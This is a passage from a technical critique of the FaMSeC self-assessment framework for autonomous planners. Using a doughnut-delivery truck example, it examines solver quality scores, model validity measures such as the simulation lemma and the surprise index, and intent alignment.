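Here r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in the surrogate's training data. The score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the candidate does as well as the trusted solver, lower scores mean worse, and higher scores mean better. In the example with means of 1 and 2, a better candidate scores 1.06.

Neither published version of the formula works as printed. The 2025 text by Israelsen and colleagues subtracts the candidate mean from the trusted mean, which would give a worse candidate a score above 1 and contradict their explanation of the scale. The 2018 paper subtracts in the right order but omits the absolute value, so scoring a worse candidate would require taking the square root of a negative number.

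Both papers also print M/5 where the formula above has 5M. According to both, the score levels off near M = 1, but with M/5 it has only reached 1.10 at that point. M stays between −1 and 1 unless the gap between the means is wider than the whole range of rewards, so an engineer who used the printed formula would get almost every score between 0.90 and 1.10. The published results go well beyond that, including a solver that scored 0.83, which would take a gap about three times the range under the printed formula. Multiplying M by 5 gives 1.99 at M = 1 and fits both the description and the results.

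The square root on the scale factor is a subjective choice. Israelsen and colleagues tried the factor without it and did not like the results, found that the scores "make sense" with it, and suggested user studies to find the best exponent. The relative influence of H and the scale factor on M does not depend on the gap between the means, even though Israelsen and colleagues wanted H to have more influence when the gap is small and the 2025 text states the opposite aim. At any size of gap, a 1 per cent increase in H raises M by 1 per cent, and the same increase in the scale factor raises M by half a per cent.

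### Where the score misleads

Suppose the trusted solver earns 100 points on average with a standard deviation of 20, and the candidate earns 80 with a standard deviation of 30. H² is 1 − 0.961 × 0.926 = 0.110, so H is 0.33. If rewards in the training data span 1,000 points, the scale factor is √0.02 = 0.14, M is −0.047 and the score is 0.88. If they span only 100 points, the score is 0.64. The table gives this case and others, all calculated with the corrected formula.

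| Trusted solver (mean, standard deviation) | Candidate (mean, standard deviation) | Reward range | I_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 20 | 80, 30 | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| 100, 20 | 80, 30 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100, 10 | 105, 10 | 100 | 1.10 |
| 100, 10 | 105, 60 | 100 | 1.35 |
| 100, 10 | 101, 60 | 100 | 1.16 |
| 100, 10 | 100, 60 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 100, 10 | 99, 60 | 100 | 0.84 |

The first two rows describe the same pair of solvers on the same task, and only the training data differ. Since r_H and r_L are extremes, a single unusual training task can change every later score. A manufacturer could bring the scores of weak solvers closer to 1 by including a few training tasks with enormous gains or losses. In a synthetic example by Israelsen and colleagues, one candidate's score falls from 0.667 to 0.002 as the range shrinks from 5 to 0.05. They present this as the intended behaviour, and some adjustment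 for scale is necessary, but nobody can interpret a score without knowing the range behind it. The score also can't be read as the percentage of the trusted solver's reward that the candidate earns. In the first two rows that percentage is 80, but the scores are 0.88 and 0.64.

The formula's treatment of spread is harder to defend. H rises when two distributions differ in any way, including spread, and the sign of the gap between the means then decides whether the whole difference counts for or against the candidate. The steady candidate with a mean of 105 scores 1.10. The erratic one with the same mean scores 1.35, even though it ends below zero in about 4 per cent of runs, which the steady one almost never does. If the candidate has the lower mean, extra spread reduces its score, which Israelsen and colleagues describe as a penalty for variance in one of their experiments. They do not mention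 that extra spread raises the score when the candidate has the higher mean. If the means are equal, the score is exactly 1 whatever the spread.

The score is also unstable when the means are close but the spreads differ. In the last three rows of the table, a two-point change in the candidate's mean moves the score from 0.84 to 1.16. With a standard deviation of 60, the mean of 1,000 simulated runs has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The same policy could therefore score better than the trusted solver in one batch of simulations and worse in another by chance.

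Treating rewards as bell curves causes further trouble because the truck's results fall into two clusters, deliveries and captures. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the assumption "can sometimes be a stretch". Suppose that, at the fork described earlier, the trusted solver picks the long road, with a mean reward of 420 and a standard deviation of 349, and a shallow search picks the short road, with a mean of 230 and a standard deviation of 871. With rewards between −1,100 and 800, the bell-curve formula gives the shallow search a score of 0.68. Israelsen and colleagues suggest the alternative of sorting the rewards into bins and computing H from the histograms. If the bins are narrow, the 500 points for a safe run on the long road and the 800 for one on the short road count as entirely different results, and the score is 0.37. If both fall into one wide bin, it is 0.81. All three scores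 rank the short road below the long one, but a dispatcher would get a very different idea of how poor the shallow search is from each.

Whatever bins are used, the comparison is based on total reward and leaves out the evaluator's minimum. An evaluator who needs at least 600 points can get them only on the short road, yet the formula lowers the shallow search's score for choosing it. Israelsen and colleagues note that other outcomes could replace total reward. This would bring solver quality closer to what the evaluator has asked for.

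They also state that no candidate can score above 1 when the trusted solver is optimal. This does not always hold, because a solver maximises discounted reward while the score uses undiscounted totals. A policy with less discounted reward than the optimal one can have a higher undiscounted total, and so score above 1.

### Experiments on two road networks

Israelsen and colleagues published four experiments in 2018, and the 2025 account describes them again. Each delivery earned 2,000 points, each capture lost 2,000, and each step on the road lost 100 or 200. The first two experiments ran the candidate and the trusted solver on the same network and compared them without a surrogate.

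The first used the network with 13 intersections and tree searches of every depth from 1 to 10, each with 100 simulated futures per decision. The depth-9 search served as the trusted solver. Depths 6 to 10 all scored about 1, and depths 1 to 3 scored much lower. This is expected because a network this small needs only a moderately deep search.

The second experiment used the network with 45 intersections, search depths from 1 to 28 in steps of three, and 1,000 futures per decision, with the depth-25 search as the reference. Only depths 22 and 28 came close to the reference. Depths 7 and 10 did very badly, so a search that is deep enough for the small town is inadequate in the larger one. A truck that moved from the small town to the larger one with the same software would need a warning about this, and this result is the best evidence that the score can be useful.

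Surprisingly, the depth-1 search scored 0.83 and beat every search from depth 4 to depth 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that searches of middling depth look far enough ahead to detect the danger from the gang but not far enough to find a way past it. On this account, the truck hesitates and accumulates time penalties, while a truck with almost no foresight keeps moving. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the shallow search at the fork, which found only penalties because the road was longer than its search depth. Extra computation can make a planner worse before it makes it better, so search depth alone is a poor guide to quality.

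The other two experiments returned to the small network with a depth-8 reference and used a surrogate to predict the reference's rewards. One varied the probability that the truck reaches the intersection it is heading for. At 0.75, a depth-3 search scored slightly below the reference and a depth-1 search far below it. At 0.25, the depth-3 search scored slightly above the reference and the depth-1 search only moderately below it. The narrower gap makes sense because planning further ahead helps less when the truck seldom reaches its intended intersection. The depth-3 search's score above 1 could mean either that it did better than the reference or that the surrogate's prediction was too low.

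The last experiment also varied the search's exploration constant. The surrogate predicted that results become volatile once the probability of a successful move falls below 0.9, and that below about 0.65 adjusting the exploration constant may do little good. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a designer could learn from these predictions alone, before sending out any truck, that such conditions call for a different solver.

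Two of FaMSeC's requirements for solver quality remain untested. The score should rise with the number of futures the tree search samples, but no experiment varied that number while holding the rest constant. The score should also work across different kinds of solver, but every solver in the experiments was a tree search. The 2018 paper argues that the second gap is not a limitation because the formula uses only rewards. That is true of the calculation, but a surrogate trained on one kind of solver may still be a poor reference for another.

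### What the surrogate leaves out

To train a surrogate, Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections and kept 341. They discarded road networks where the truck started right next to its destination or the gang. They also discarded those with so many roads that people would struggle to read the map, because they used the same set in a study with human participants. They trained one small neural network to predict the trusted solver's mean reward and another to predict the spread of its rewards. Each had two hidden layers of ten units.

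The prediction used only the number of intersections and the probability of a successful move. It left out the layout of the roads, the distance to the destination and the gang's starting position, though Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that such features are probably relevant. This is a serious weakness, because solver quality is supposed to distinguish a bad planner from a hard task, and the prediction omits most of what makes a task hard.

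For example, suppose two towns have 20 intersections each and the same probability of a successful move, but the first has several escape routes and the second has a single road past the gang. The trusted solver averages 500 points in the first town and −700 in the second. The surrogate doesn't distinguish between the towns, so it predicts something like −100 for both. Suppose also that a candidate solver does exactly as well as the trusted solver in each town. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the reward range is 4,000, the candidate scores 1.20 in the first town and 0.80 in the second, although it should score 1 in both.

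The published data may contain the same error. Israelsen and colleagues plotted both worked scores for the 341 networks, marked which deliveries succeeded, and found that successes were more common where both scores were high. They take this as a sign that the scores work as intended. But according to their appendix, the trusted solver itself produced the policies, so a perfect surrogate would have scored solver quality at about 1 on every network. Any substantial spread in the score reflects errors in the surrogate's predictions, and a surrogate that ignores the layout will predict too much reward on hard networks and too little on easy ones. Those errors would be enough to make the score rise with success, even though only one solver was involved.

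The reference solver was also weak. The appendix sets its depth to 3, which coped best with the widest variety of tasks on modest computing resources. In the first experiment, depth 3 was among the solvers that scored much lower than depth 9 on the small network, though that experiment used fewer simulated futures. The appendix also doesn't match the later experiments, which list a depth-8 reference and vary an exploration constant that the appendix's surrogate does not take as an input. Readers trying to reproduce those scores would not know which surrogate to build.

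The surrogate's errors were large and fell little during training. Israelsen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the deliveries and argue that the errors matter less than they seem to, because candidate and trusted rewards usually differ by a wide margin. That defence is fair if the aim is only to catch gross failures, but it does not support fine distinctions such as "slightly more capable".

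A neural network also returns a prediction for any input, however unlike its training data. The larger of the two experimental road networks has 45 intersections, which is outside the training range of 8 to 35, and an ordinary surrogate would give no indication of that. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues wanted the surrogate to report its own uncertainty, and they later named Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes as models that could. This uncertainty is separate from the spread of the trusted solver's rewards, which describes how much luck affects a delivery and can be wide even when the surrogate was trained on thousands of similar towns.

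### Bounds and direct tests

Some solvers can limit their own error without any reference. An optimality-gap bound is a proven limit on how much reward a policy loses compared with the optimal one, even when nobody knows the optimal policy. Value iteration provides such a bound almost for free. Let δ be the largest change in any state's value during the last sweep. Each further sweep would shrink the changes by at least the discount factor γ, so all the remaining changes together come to no more than δ(γ + γ² + …) = δγ/(1 − γ). The policy that follows from the current values loses at most twice that:

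loss ≤ 2δγ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.95 and a last change of 1 point, the truck's plan is within 38 points of the optimum from any starting position. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 198 points, so a planner that gives more weight to distant rewards needs more sweeps for the same guarantee.

This is more informative to an engineer than I_S. It is measured in reward points and depends on neither a trusted solver nor a set of training tasks. Like I_S, it assumes that the model is correct. However, only value iteration provides it with so little computation, and the largest problems need tree search.

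For larger problems, one can sometimes find an upper bound on the optimum by solving an easier version of the task. Suppose the truck at the fork could find out in advance on which roads the gang would catch it. If captures on the two roads are independent, it would take the short road 70 per cent of the time and earn 800 points. In another 28.5 per cent of cases it would take the long road safely and earn 500, and in the remaining 1.5 per cent it would lose 1,100 on either road. The average is 686 points, which no real policy can beat. A truck that always takes the long road averages 420, so it is provably within 266 points of the best possible result. In fact the long road is the best choice and the true gap is zero. Such bounds are valid but often too loose to distinguish a good planner from a mediocre one.

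The simplest alternative is to give the same solver much more computing time on the actual task and see whether the results improve. The first two experiments did this, so their results are easier to trust than those that relied on the surrogate. A direct test accounts for the layout of the town because both solvers are run on the same roads. It takes more computation, but it does not have to run on the truck, since a depot computer could test a random sample of the next day's deliveries overnight.

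Such a test needs a reference that is far stronger than the candidate. On the larger network, anyone who compared the depth-1 search with depth 4, or even depth 19, would have concluded that more depth did not help, but the policies at depth 22 and above were much better. It is safer to try several depths, including some deep enough for the search to reach the destination from the starting point.

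A depot can also skip the I_S formula and report how often each solver meets the evaluator's standard, with the two rates side by side. At the fork, with a minimum of zero points, the rates would be 95 per cent for the trusted solver and 70 per cent for the shallow search. With only 100 simulated runs of each, this gap would be about five times its standard error.

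## Model validity: whether the planner's picture of the world is good enough

Outcome assessment and solver quality both rely on simulated runs inside the planner's model. If the model is wrong, a truck can have a strong solver and a high predicted success rate and still drive into the gang's ambush on the long road. FaMSeC's model validity factor (I_M) should detect this problem. Israelsen and colleagues define it as how well the events a system predicts match what it then observes. They discuss several ways to measure it but don't settle on a formula.

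### Fit to the data, to the plan and to the decision

A model can be "good enough" in one sense and not in another. The phrase can mean that the model fits the data collected so far, that it fits the situations the new plan will lead to, or that its errors are too small to change the choice of plan.

At the fork described earlier, the long road earns an average of 500 − 1,600p points, where p is the risk of capture. The short road earns 230 points, so the long road is better when p is below about 17 per cent. The truck's model estimates p at 5 per cent. If the true risk is 15 per cent, that estimate is badly wrong, but the long road is still the right choice. If the model's estimate were 16 per cent and the true risk were 18, the estimate would be nearly right, but the truck would take the long road when the short one was better.

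The log can also lack data on the options the truck rejected. Suppose the gang loses interest in the short road and the capture risk there drops from 30 to 10 per cent. That road now earns 610 points on average, against 420 for the long one. A truck that always takes the long road will never collect the data that would show this, however well its model fits its log. The truck can therefore forecast the result of its chosen plan accurately with a model that is right only about that plan, but to choose well it also needs the model to be right about the alternatives.

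### How small errors grow

Suppose the model gives the gang a 1 per cent chance of catching the truck at each step, and the true chance is 2 per cent. Over 50 steps, the model predicts that the truck survives with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61 per cent, but the true probability is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. An error of one percentage point per step is enough to make a plan that usually fails look likely to succeed.

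Telling the two rates apart takes about 800 observed steps, for a one-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error. Over those steps, the truck would be captured 8 times on average if the model were right and 16 times at the true rate. Since a capture ends the run, 800 steps at the true rate would cover about 25 attempts at a 50-step delivery, and the bakery would lose about 16 loads of doughnuts while collecting the data.

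A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much damage such errors can do. It compares the value of one policy in two MDPs that share their states and actions but differ in rewards and transition probabilities. Let ε_R be the largest error in any expected reward. Let ε_T be the largest L1 error in the transitions, which means the absolute differences in probability added up over all possible next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

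|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The model underestimates the probability of capture by 0.01 and overestimates the probability of escape by 0.01, so its L1 error is 0.02. With γ at 0.95 and no error in the rewards, the lemma bounds the value error at 3.8. The highest possible value is 20.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further 0.02 of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability that the model and the world still place on the same states. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε_T/2 of it, here 99 per cent, so at least 61 per cent is left after 50 steps. This leads to a smaller bound:

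|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, the new bound is 3.2. The difference between the two bounds matters more when distant rewards count for more. With γ at 0.995, the original lemma allows an error of 398, which rules out nothing because the highest possible value is 200. The new bound limits the error to 133.

No tighter bound is possible using only these quantities, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of MDPs that reaches it. The system earns 1 point per step forever in one MDP, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a state that earns nothing and that it can never leave. Being caught by the gang is much like entering that state, so a small error in the planner's estimate of the risk of capture is close to the most harmful error of its size.

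If a model's estimate of any plan's value is off by at most some bound, the plan chosen with that model can be worse than the best plan by up to twice the bound, because the estimate may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

The lemma is of little practical use as a measure of model validity. It needs the largest error in any state, which nobody knows, and it is very loose for a task like the truck's. The truck's rewards run from −1,000 to 1,000, so a bound of 3.2 becomes 6,400 points, although the best and worst results at the fork are only 1,900 points apart. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses the model's error on the collected data instead of the largest error anywhere, but adds a term for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the one that collected the data. A low error on that data is therefore weak evidence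 that the model is good enough for a new plan that leads to different states.

### Likelihood and goodness-of-fit tests

Israelsen and colleagues suggest treating model validity as goodness of fit. The truck logs its states, actions and rewards on every run, and the system estimates how plausible it is that its MDP generated the log. If the states, actions and rewards are defined correctly, only the transition probabilities need checking.

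The likelihood of a log is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the transitions that occurred. Every extra step lowers it, so it is useful only for comparing models on the same log. If the model assigns zero probability to any of those transitions, the likelihood is zero.

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a single model is consistent with the data. Suppose the model gives the truck a probability of 0.7 of reaching the intersection ahead, and in the log it did so 60 times in 100. The chi-squared test divides each squared gap between observed and expected counts by the expected count and adds the results: 10²/70 + 10²/30 = 4.8. If the model were correct, about 3 per cent of logs would produce a total at least this large, so a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the model. The 3 per cent is not the probability that the model is correct, which also depends on what other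 models are plausible.

This test pools all the intersections, so it would miss a model that is too optimistic in one part of town and too pessimistic in another. Testing each situation separately takes far more data. On the larger of the two road networks, the 2,025 pairs of positions and five actions make 10,125 combinations. Thirty observations of each would take over 300,000 moves, and at the 5 per cent level a correct model would still fail about 500 of the tests. Even the pooled test would give about 18 false alarms a year if the depot ran it every day on that day's data.

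With enough data, the opposite problem appears. After a million moves, the test will almost certainly reject a model with a transition probability of 0.7 when the true value is 0.698, even though the error would hardly affect a delivery. Israelsen and colleagues add that standard tests exist for models with explicit transition probabilities, but that testing remains an open problem when the probabilities are only implicit in a simulator or a neural network. Tree search often uses this kind of simulator for planning.

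### The surprise index

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) gives a formula for model validity based on a statistic called the surprise index. The index for an observed outcome is the sum of the probabilities the model assigned to all less likely outcomes, so a low value means the outcome was surprising. The robot calculates the index for each variable its designers chose to monitor, such as its position along each axis, and reports the lowest value.

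Suppose the truck's model allows three outcomes when the truck tries to go straight. The table shows the index for each outcome, along with a variant that also takes into account the probability of the observed outcome.

| Outcome | Probability in the model | Surprise index | Variant that counts the outcome itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended intersection | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Neighbour on the left | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
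| Neighbour on the right | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The most likely outcome scores only 0.3, and one expected on a tenth of moves scores zero. With an alarm threshold of 0.05, a perfectly correct model would trigger an alarm on 10 per cent of moves and at least once in 99.5 per cent of 50-move runs. The variant, an ordinary p-value, would never trigger an alarm here, even if the truck went right every time.

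For continuous quantities such as position, the two versions agree. If the model is correct, the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm on one check in twenty. Over 50 independent checks of one variable, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 per cent. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent requires a threshold of about 0.001.

Conlon and colleagues tested the score on a small wheeled robot, with 20 runs in each condition. In simulation, the score averaged 0.88 when the robot's model was accurate, 0.16 when the model left out a patch of ground that halved the robot's speed, and 0.08 when a wall missing from the model blocked the way. On a real robot, with sandbags and a cardboard box as obstacles, the averages were 0.91, 0.60 and 0.26.

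The score clearly responds to faults in the model, but 0.88 is suspiciously high. With well-calibrated predictions, the index for one variable averages 0.5, and the lowest of three can't average more than that. The model's predictions were probably much vaguer than they needed to be. In a related experiment, the researchers gave the predictions a minimum standard deviation of one metre, in an arena of 4 by 10 metres. With that spread, a robot 15 centimetres from its predicted position scores 0.88, and it has to stray nearly two metres before its score falls below 0.05. A model can therefore score highly by making predictions so vague that even large errors fall within the expected range.

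The index needs only one observation and a stored prediction, and a check took the robot about three milliseconds. But it scores each moment separately, so it can't detect the doubled capture risk. A capture is the least likely outcome whether its probability is 1 or 2 per cent, so it scores zero either way, and the index doesn't count whether there have been 8 captures or 16.

### Comparing whole distributions

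Persistent errors like this one show up only when a system pools many observations. *Model Proficiency in Centralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Guerra, Guidi and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of pooling them for a team of four sensors that track a moving target by measuring their distance from it. In the simulation, obstructions made two of the sensors overestimate the distance, one by 2.7 metres and the other by 0.07 metres. The team tracked the target with a correct model and again with one that assumed every sensor had a clear line of sight.

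The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Guerra and colleagues calculate each measurement's percentile within its predicted distribution. If the model is correct, these percentiles spread out evenly over time, and the test checks whether they do. It needs at least dozens of measurements. At the 5 per cent level, it rejects the model only if the gap exceeds about 0.27 with 25 measurements, or 0.14 with 100. Their version records how far a measurement falls from the middle of the prediction but not on which side, so a small constant bias is harder to detect. The test also suits positions and speeds better than yes-or-no events such as captures. A single test rejects a correct model one time in twenty, but a system that repeats it after every new measurement will eventually reject even a correct model.

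The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much a model's probabilities Q differ from the true ones P:

D = Σ P(x) ln (P(x) / Q(x))

This measure requires the true distribution, which only a simulation can provide. A robot therefore couldn't compute it in the field, so Guerra and colleagues use it as a benchmark for the other two measures. It has no false-alarm rate until someone estimates P from data and sets a threshold.

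The remaining measure, the measurement prediction bound, is based on the model's estimate of how accurate its predictions can be. The system compares the expected squared error with the actual squared error. In the simulation, both models had the same expected error, but only the correct model's actual error was as low as expected. A system with a wrong model can therefore be as confident as one with the right model, and only a comparison with real measurements reveals the difference.

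The published score for this comparison is the gap between the actual and expected squared errors, divided by the expected one. A lower score is meant to indicate a better model. But for a single measurement with bell-curve errors, a correct model scores 0.97 on average, and a model so vague that its errors are always far smaller than predicted also scores close to 1. To tell them apart, the system has to average the squared errors over many measurements before computing the score, and collecting enough measurements for a threshold with few false alarms takes time.

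All three measures flagged the wrong model, but the larger bias was more than five times the 0.5-metre measurement noise. Detecting the 0.07-metre bias on its own would take about 320 measurements, even with a test designed for it, but each simulation lasted only 100 time steps.

### Checking the assumptions one by one

The measures so far compare predictions with observations. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) instead check the designers' assumptions. They list the assumptions behind each of the robot's algorithms, for example that the camera has little noise, the wheels turn at the expected speed and the obstacles stay still. For each assumption they write a small program, called an alignment checker, that tests whether it currently holds. Progress checkers, which track things like average speed and distance covered,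 help catch what the list leaves out.

The robot turns these readings into a forecast by searching its earlier runs for moments with similar readings. For each one, it calculates the ratio of actual to planned time for the rest of the task, then scales the duration of its current plan by that ratio. The predicted probability of success is the weighted share of these cases that would finish on time.

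Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that drives through mazes to its charger, another in a grid world, and a real robot arm that arranges nine blocks on a table. In the mazes, the number of violated assumptions correlated strongly with completion time (coefficients of 0.78 to 0.89). Forecasts based on alignment checkers separated successes from failures earlier than those based on progress alone, because the checkers can detect a noisy camera before it slows the robot down.

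The forecasts were sometimes wrong or slow to change. When a wheel had more severe damage than in any training run, the robot detected the violations but kept predicting success for a long time. In the robot arm test, a person kept moving blocks just before the arm could grasp them. The checker for a changing world didn't work properly, so the forecast from the alignment checkers stayed high, while the progress checkers detected the problem within about 40 seconds. In the grid world, no alignment checker covered collisions with walls, so the alignment forecast took several steps to react when the robot kept hitting them. A progress checker that counted collisions lowered the progress forecast sooner. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a layer that estimates whether the forecast is correct.

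Each of the grid robot's seven sensors is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so 97 per cent of 50-step runs contain at least one false reading. The method handles these errors better than a simple alarm would, because earlier runs contained them too, and isolated ones rarely mattered. When the light changed slightly during one of the arm's runs, several checkers reported violations, but the forecast stayed high and the arm finished in under a minute.

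Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system rests on a "staggeringly large" number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computation than the planning itself. They add that a violated assumption may only change the odds of success, since the gang's motorcycles, for example, might break down. This last objection is weaker against a method that learns from experience how much each violation matters. Cao and colleagues also found that subsets of their checkers still predicted success well in the mazes. However, the self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the maze robot's own algorithms.

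### Before the first run

A truck in a new town has no log to test its model against. Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking the model's formal properties instead, such as whether some sequence of actions reaches the destination or escapes a dangerous area with at least a minimum probability. This can expose a broken model, such as a map with no route to the destination, but it can't show whether the real gang behaves differently from the modelled one.

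A more useful step is to work out how wrong the model would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the dispatcher wants at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving 50 steps. That requires a capture risk below 1.4 per cent per step, and the model's figure is 1 per cent. The decision therefore depends on a margin of 0.4 percentage points in a figure nobody has checked. This calculation requires no data, and it shows which number to investigate first.

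The first few runs give less evidence than they seem to. After 100 steps without a capture, the true risk could still be as high as 3 per cent per step, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the chance of surviving the next 50 steps would be only 22 per cent. A test on so little data will rarely reject any model. A model validity score should therefore be reported with the amount of data behind it, and if there is no data, it should be reported as "unknown" rather than as a middling number.

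Assumption checks can help here, since the truck can test its cameras and compare its map with what it sees before it sets off. In the maze and block-arranging tasks, a camera showed the whole scene from the start, and forecasts made at that point were already informative. But they drew on the same robot's training runs under other conditions, so only the maze or the arrangement of blocks was new.

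### Whether a finer model is a better one

According to FaMSeC, model validity should rise when the planner represents time and space more finely. This is true when the model's errors come from coarseness. In the group's experiments, the gang catches the truck when both occupy the same intersection. If the two swap intersections in a single time step, they pass each other on the road, but the model records no capture. A model with positions along each road could represent that encounter.

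But a finer model can be just as wrong. A model that divides each time step into ten, with a capture risk of about 0.1 per cent in each, still predicts 61 per cent survival when the true rate is 36 per cent. Discovering the error also takes just as much driving, because 8,000 short steps cover the same time as 800 long ones. Extra resolution also doesn't add a missing variable, such as the effect of rain on the sensors.

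The finer model is also much harder to solve. With ten times as many positions for both the truck and the gang, the larger network has 202,500 pairs instead of 2,025, and a tree search has to go ten times as deep to look equally far ahead. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the solver may then need more samples or time, but they do not mention the effect on testing. Dividing the same log among a hundred times as many situations leaves so few observations in each that tests of individual situations will rarely reject the model. A score based on those tests could rise just because there were fewer observations per situation.

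### Simulators, and models that predict well but plan badly

Robots that plan with a simulator often do worse in the real world, a difference roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error in a policy's value at each time step into two parts. Response error arises when the simulator gives the wrong reward for an action in a given state, as when a traffic jam doubles the penalty for taking a road and the truck's model doesn't account for it. State-displacement error arises when the simulator puts the system in the wrong states. If the model predicts that the truck will have crossed the bridge by the fifth step, but the truck is still two intersections short of it, every later prediction starts from the wrong place, even if the model's rewards are all correct.

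Likelihood does not show this drift directly, because it scores each transition from the truck's actual state. It also weights errors by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. Suppose one model has the truck's steering right but gives the ambush a 5 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 30 per cent. A second model has the ambush right but gives the truck a 60 per cent chance of reaching its intended intersection when the true chance is 70 per cent. In a log of 1,000 ordinary moves and ten passes through the ambush, the first model loses about 3 units of log-likelihood compared with the true probabilities, and the second loses about 22. Likelihood therefore strongly favours the first model, even though a planner using it would send the truck into the ambush.

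Planning makes the effect of model errors worse because the planner tends to choose routes that the model overrates. Suppose ten routes are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50 points. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which on average is 77 points too high, even though the errors over all ten routes average zero. The model's accuracy across the whole town therefore overstates its accuracy on the route the truck will take. A depot can check for this by comparing predicted and actual results only for routes the planner chose, and by planning again with other models that fit the log about equally well. If those models lead to different routes, the data can't yet support the planner's choice.

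The scores also differ between simulation and reality. The surprise-based score fell to an average of 0.16 when the simulated robot hit unexpected rough ground, but only to 0.60 when the real robot did. An alarm tuned in the simulator and set to trigger below 0.5 would therefore miss the average real case.

### Reassessment during a task

A forecast made before departure goes out of date when conditions change, but repeating the full assessment at every step would take too much computing time. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses surprise to decide when to repeat the assessment. The robot simulates the task before it starts and stores the predicted states for each time step. As it drives, it compares its observations with these predictions. If the surprise index falls below a threshold, which indicates a poor match, the robot simulates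 the rest of the task from its present position and reports a new outcome assessment.

In a simulated delivery task, a robot chose among three destinations on a grid with craters and patches of dust. When the researchers moved the obstacles at the tenth step, a robot that reassessed itself when something unexpected happened made more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start, with 100 attempts per method. Reassessment didn't help when the obstacles stayed in place.

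In 2024 experiments by Conlon and colleagues, raising the threshold made the robot reassess more often, which kept its forecasts closer to those of a robot that reassessed at every step but took more computing time. Each reassessment took about 46 seconds on average because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. With one check per second and a threshold of 0.05, even a well-calibrated model of a single variable would trigger a false alarm about every 20 seconds of driving, so a robot that stopped to reassess each time would spend about 70 per cent of its time reassessing. Ten simulated runs are also too few for a precise forecast.

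The more basic limitation is that the robot reassesses with the same model that just failed. This didn't matter in the 2023 task, because the robot's model of its own movement was exactly right and only its map was out of date. It could correct the map because its sensors detected the new obstacles. In the threshold experiments, too, the researchers gave the robot a sensor that could detect the rough ground. A truck that finds the gang waiting at an intersection can update the gang's position, but if it still models the gang as always giving chase, its new forecast will contain the same error.

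A truck could guard against this by counting alarms that continue after it has reassessed. If the model is correct and the checks are independent, the chance of three alarms in a row at a threshold of 0.05 is 1 in 8,000. Consecutive position errors tend to be correlated, so the real chance would be higher, but a run of alarms would still be a good reason to withdraw the forecast and ask the dispatcher for help instead of simulating the task again.

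## Intent alignment: whether the system is solving the task the user meant

Suppose the long road at the fork is full of potholes that would crush 40 of the truck's 100 doughnuts, while no doughnuts would be crushed on the short road. The truck's rewards depend on time, capture and arrival, but not on the condition of the cargo. The bakery's owner wants as many intact doughnuts delivered as possible.

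| | Long road | Short road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of delivery | 95% | 70% |
| Average reward | 420 | 230 |
| Intact doughnuts after a safe run | 60 | 100 |
| Average intact doughnuts | 57 | 70 |

The truck takes the long road and delivers, on average, 13 fewer intact doughnuts than it could. The three factors described so far would not reveal the problem, because the truck and the gang move just as the model predicts, the solver has found the best policy for its rewards, and 95 per cent of runs meet a minimum of zero points.

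FaMSeC's intent alignment factor (I_A) should detect this kind of failure. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues suggested that a system with a natural language interface could assess how well it maps a user's words to reward functions. Their later account extends the factor to the whole MDP and divides it into correctness and coverage.

### Correctness and coverage

Correctness is how closely the preferences built into the MDP match the user's. Coverage is how far the MDP's states, actions and other parts are necessary and sufficient to describe everything relevant to the task.

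If the long road always crushes 40 doughnuts, the truck has a correctness problem. The truck's state includes its position, so the designer can deduct points for completing the long road. Any deduction above 200 points would make the short road the better choice.

Suppose the damage depends on how fast the truck hits the potholes, and the model has no variable for speed. A careful run and a rough run can then produce the same record of positions and actions. Every reward function gives them the same total, so changing the rewards can't make the truck drive carefully. This is a coverage problem, and the designer has to add speed to the states and slowing down to the actions. A deadline can cause the same problem. Without a clock in the state, the rewards can penalize each time step, but they can't make the doughnuts worthless after eight o'clock.

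### Why comparing reward numbers fails

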